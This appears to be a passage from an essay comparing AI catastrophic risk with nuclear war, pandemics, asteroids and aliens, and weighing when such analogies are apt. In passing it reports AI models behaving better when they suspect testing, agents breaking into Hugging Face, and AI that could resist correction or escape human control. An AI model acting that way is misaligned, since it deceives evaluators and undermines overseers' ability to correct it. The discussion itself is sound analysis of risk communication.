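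The register was not designed to measure whether officials believe in the danger. Ministers use it to decide what hospitals, police forces and local councils should be ready for in the next few years. A permanent loss of human control would be hard to fit into a reasonable worst case, and stockpiles and emergency services would do little against it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that the government was looking "very carefully" at claims that AI posed a risk like pandemics or nuclear war, so the missing entry is not proof of indifference. Officials could also put AI on such a chart without much confidence in a number, because they already use wide bands. The pandemic band runs from 5% to 25%, a fivefold range. The tournament's two groups differed eightfold in their median estimates for extinction by AI, and individual forecasters differed by much more.

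## Which features make a comparison apt

Warheads and viruses each resemble AI in some respects, and whether their differences from AI matter depends on what the speaker wants to show. Tegmark's asteroid is a fair comparison for arguing that people should study a danger before they are certain of it. It is a poor guide to the probability of an AI catastrophe, because astronomers can estimate an asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

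### Seven features

The usual comparators differ from one another, and from AI, on seven features that affect how seriously people take a threat:

| Threat | Does its source exist? | Is there a past frequency? | Is the mechanism understood? | Does it act on its own goals? | Can people prevent it? | Does its source bring benefits? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Two bombs in one war | Yes, except some effects on climate | No | Yes | Some, such as nuclear power | Probably not |
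| Unobserved aliens | Unknown | None | No | Presumably | Probably not | Unknown | Perhaps |
| Approaching aliens | Yes, in the story | None | No | Yes | Not their arrival | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Asteroid | Yes | Well measured | Yes | No | Yes, if small and found early | No | Only a very large one |
| Natural pandemic | Yes | Long record | Yes | No | Partly | No | Very unlikely |
| Engineered pandemic | The tools do | None confirmed | Largely | The makers do, the pathogen does not | Partly | Yes, in medicine | Perhaps |
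| AI | AI does, superintelligence does not | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

Informed people disagree about four of the seven entries for AI. The critics in Noema see no realistic path to extinction, but others describe several. Some observers think the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing goals of their own, and others think they were doing what people had set them up to do. Cowen doubts anyone can stop AI, but people who call for a pause think governments could agree on one.

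Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. That doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worry, since worried people are more likely to read about them.

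The row for AI also covers at least two different threats. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the entries should be nearly the same as for an engineered pandemic. A misaligned superintelligence is more like the approaching aliens, except that people would have built it. So a speaker has to decide which AI catastrophe they mean before choosing an analogy.

A few of the entries describe what governments have done so far rather than permanent features of the threat. People can partly prevent pandemics because, as *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out, doctors and laboratories must report diseases to well-known bodies, and there are clear standards for handling dangerous pathogens. The essay found no comparable international laws against developing or misusing dangerous AI. Governments could reduce this difference by passing such laws.

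### Why counting similarities does not work

Counting the features that AI shares with a comparator can mislead, because some similarities weaken an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant made an analogy's conclusion a little more probable, but an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows a resemblance having the opposite effect. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

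Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the cases, and vertical relations connect the features within a single case. For Reid's argument about life on other planets, "both have moons" is horizontal, while any effect of a moon on life is vertical. Hesse required three things of a good scientific analogy: some observable similarities, a causal connection between the known features and the inferred one, and no essential difference between the cases. Physicists once understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid, but Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

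Paul Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. Franklin reasonably predicted that metal points would attract lightning, even though he knew of no causal link between that attraction and the properties he listed. We also need to know what an analogy is for before we can tell which differences are essential. Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two of his own. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to infer. Second, we must have reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which requires that there be no critical difference between the two cases.

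In English and Scottish law, the chance to inspect a product can matter more than visible similarities between cases. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. An important reason was that a consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but another court refused to apply the principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and in fact knew about the defects.

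By the same reasoning, a comparison between threats is apt for a given question when the features that determine the comparator's rank on that question also hold for AI. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* includes the argument that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, which they already regulate, it might do more harm than good. But the same is true of many things that governments leave alone. They restricted cigarettes largely because researchers had measured how many smokers died. The comparison is therefore apt for AI harms that someone has measured, but not for extinction.

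We have to know already that the features hold for AI, but we still need the comparator to connect them to the result. The judges in the lift case could see for themselves that the passengers had no chance to inspect the repair, but they needed the earlier ruling to show that this created a duty.

There may be no general rule for deciding when such a connection carries over. The philosopher John Norton argues that people should stop looking for one, because each good analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Bartha (2020) calls this view minimalist in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. Galileo's inference that the Moon has mountains fits it. He saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens when the Sun strikes mountain tops on Earth. The shared fact was that light and shadow work the same way in both places. With AI, people often disagree about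 the shared fact itself. Those who compare a superintelligence with a conquering army need some fact about power that covers both, and they have not agreed on one.

### The test applied to probability

An alien invasion is among the least probable of these catastrophes when nobody has found any aliens and they would have to cross an enormous distance to reach us. AI already exists on Earth, so Omaar's comparison is not apt for judging how probable an AI catastrophe is, though that doesn't make one probable.

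An engineered pandemic is a better analogy, at least for misuse. Its probability depends on whether the tools exist, how much skill they require and whether anyone wants to use them, and so does the probability that someone will misuse AI to kill on a large scale. Forecasters can therefore use the same method of estimating each step separately, but they can't borrow a number, because nobody has measured the probability of an engineered pandemic either. The analogy is much weaker for loss of control, since a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe that no human wanted.

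The analogy of an approaching starship fails in a less obvious way, because it assumes the ship will arrive. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, should put the overall risk at 4%. If they picture a ship already on its way, they will tend to put it at 10%. The analogy is apt only for thinking about the risk once superintelligence arrives, and even there it leaves out what developers can do to shape an AI system before it is powerful.

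### The test applied to severity

A few decisions could start a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people, some immediately and many more through hunger. An AI catastrophe could kill as many, most obviously if AI helped to start a nuclear war or design a pathogen. The comparison is therefore apt for the number of possible deaths, as long as it isn't taken to mean that such a catastrophe is likely.

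Toby Ord ranks nuclear war below AI on his list of existential threats because he expects the survivors to recover. People who had permanently lost control to AI could not recover, so "as bad as nuclear war" understates this kind of catastrophe. Hostile aliens with better technology are a more apt comparison, because the main danger is also that people could not get control back from them. People disagree about whether any AI system will ever be in that position, and no comparison can settle the question.

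The test can give yet another result for how to regulate AI. Hatz found that researchers who study domestic safety rules mostly draw on nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. One proposal borrows the principle that a reactor's operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, so that the regulator doesn't have to prove the reactor dangerous. The principle suits AI because AI, like nuclear power, is a useful technology that companies run and that can fail badly. But it is harder to apply to AI because nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour as well as engineers can explain a reactor's.

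"The nuclear analogy" is several analogies, and it is a mistake to accept or reject them all together. A commenter on the essay about biological risk made a similar complaint about its title, arguing that a difference between two things is neither compelling nor uncompelling in itself, because it may undermine one point but not another. The commenter thought adding "often" would improve the title.

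### The case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, would prefer people to rely on comparisons much less. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he lists ten he dislikes, including Hinton's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. He accepts that a comparison can explain a new idea or convey how someone pictures AI. But he says listeners often mistake it for an argument and think the speaker has a credible model of how AI will behave when there isn't one.

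Barnett also suspects that people choose comparisons for the impression they give. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had mentioned people who carefully raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which then tears their faces off as an adult. Barnett asks why the example is a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a good upbringing might not produce a safe adult, but it gives no reason to expect AI to turn out like a chimpanzee rather than a dog.

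The test from the law cases helps decide whether AI is more like a dog or a chimpanzee. Dogs are mostly safe because people have bred them for tameness over thousands of years, which nobody has done with chimpanzees. AI developers also select for good behaviour, which supports the comparison with dogs. But some AI models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, whereas a puppy can't save its good behaviour for when it suspects a breeder is watching. The better comparison depends on how well the developers' selection works, which researchers can study without using either analogy.

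Barnett would approve of that last step, since he wants people to use "detailed object-level arguments" instead. Several readers replied that such arguments also depend on how the speaker chooses to describe AI. Barnett's own post describes a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes" in it. One reader objected that this makes AI sound like a child. The reader argued that if the passage had begun by describing AIs as incomprehensible alien minds, it would have sounded alarming to predict that they would be everywhere and befriend hundreds of millions of people. The reader thought an explicit comparison was more honest, because people can see what it assumes and dispute it.

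Barnett answered that he had been deliberately evocative there and was not presenting an argument, which answers the charge of inconsistency. But the reader is right that changing the description can change how people see the same facts, and words such as "agent" and "tool" do this even in technical writing. Still, some descriptions are more loaded than others. Other researchers can check a result such as "the model attacked in every sample", but they can't check "the model is a lion cub" in the same way. Where there is direct evidence, it should count for more than any comparison, but there can be none about a superintelligence until somebody builds one.

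Another reply is that an analogy can raise a question without answering it. One reader suggested replacing "must" with "may" in the principle that things alike in some ways must be alike in others. On this view, comparing AI alignment to steering a rocket shouldn't convince anyone that humanity is doomed, but it might prompt a researcher to ask which assumptions of control engineering hold for AI.

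Analogies have both helped and misled scientists. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance, and later experiments proved him right. In the nineteenth century some physicists compared the light given off by atoms to the sound of tuning forks and spent years looking for musical harmonics in it. The correct explanation came from quantum theory. Both analogies raised good questions, but the second also influenced where physicists looked for an answer, which is the danger that worries Barnett.

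Barnett also complains that people, at least on forums such as LessWrong, resist comparing AI with domesticated animals much more than comparing it with aliens, which nobody has ever met. A reader defended the alien comparison, saying that aliens stand for not knowing what will happen and so are unlikely to make anyone overconfident. Barnett replied that the word makes him think of something much more specific, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination. Both may be describing their own reactions correctly, and only a survey could show which reaction is more common.

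### One comparison or several

Kevin Kohler, who has analysed seven popular comparisons for AI, takes a milder view than Barnett. He considers all of them imperfect, because no precedent comes close to matching AI on the fifty or more characteristics that matter for governing it. He still finds them useful for exploring an uncertain future and explaining complex ideas, but warns that relying too heavily on one leads to blind spots and overconfidence. From working with experts in many fields, he has the impression that they anchor their thinking in very different analogies.

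Electricity, one of Kohler's seven analogies, is a natural choice for someone who expects AI to spread through every industry. It is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because factories that adopted electric motors were mostly replacing one artificial source of power with another. Kohler thinks the Industrial Revolution, in which many labourers lost their jobs, is a better guide to that effect. Electricity also has no goals, and the people who installed it understood how it worked.

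Using several comparisons makes it easier to notice what each one leaves out. A person who thinks only of nuclear war may forget that AI could resist correction, and one who thinks only of aliens may forget that companies make AI and profit from it. But several comparisons that support the same conclusion are not always stronger than one. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists historical precedents for thirteen different dangers of superintelligence, ranging from cancer cells to Otto von Bismarck. These precedents make each danger easier to imagine but can't supply a base rate. Barnett says that anyone arguing from past cases should search for all the relevant ones, including those that weaken the argument.

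### How comparisons affect policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counted 55 comparisons people make for AI. Some describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), and others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Maas doesn't try to pick the best. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he thinks none of them is strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose carefully because their choice could shape AI policy.

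He describes how comparisons can attract money and engineers to a technology, decide which academics study it, put it on the political agenda, make some policies seem more natural than others, and affect how judges apply old laws. For example, American law protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if judges treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for its false statements if they treat it as the author of what it produces. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law.

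Comparisons with threats can also imply policies. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons suggests secrecy, treaties and a race between states, while comparing it to a pandemic suggests monitoring and early warning. A minister could accept either comparison without noticing the policy choice it implies. Maas quotes two other scholars who warn that an analogy can serve its immediate purpose while hiding important differences, and so establish an understanding with "dangerous and long-lasting implications".

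It is harder to show that the words cause the policies. The American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas reports that this helped expand the military's role in computer security. But military leaders may have liked the word because they already wanted that role. The influence is easier to see in courts, since judges have to explain which earlier cases they are following.

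### Do comparisons change people's minds?

A 2011 study that Maas describes gives some idea of the size of the effect. People who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher law enforcement. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies like those used in public health, but most of them still favoured law enforcement, by a smaller majority.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test of different arguments for AI risk on about 570 people. They gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, read an argument and could then change their answer. When the argument came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3%. Whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box also made a considerable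 difference, which suggests that many of them had no firm number in mind.

The argument that compared AI to a second intelligent species raised estimates less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. This suggests a weakness in the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which relies on the standing of its signatories. But the statement was also meant to make it easier for experts to speak openly, and a survey of the public can't show whether it did.

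Some people object to the comparison in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collected reasons from members of the public, such as "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support action on AI, and that comparing it with a threat they take more seriously could provoke a backlash, but adds that its data do not clearly show this happening. People who dislike a comparison may have been unconcerned about AI before they read it.

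Other experiments test warnings of catastrophe in general. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. These results are compatible, because a message can worry people without moving them to act. The second study also weakens the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it doesn't show whether such talk distracts legislators.

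None of these experiments compares nuclear war with aliens or asteroids as a way of describing AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that could test this. Its participants answer questions about AI, read a packet on its risks and then answer again. They are randomly assigned to packets that differ in which technology they cover and whether the wording makes AI sound human. Researchers could keep the facts in the packet the same and change only the comparator, then ask separately how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. If the nuclear version raised estimates of probability as well as severity, participants would be drawing a conclusion that the comparison doesn't support.
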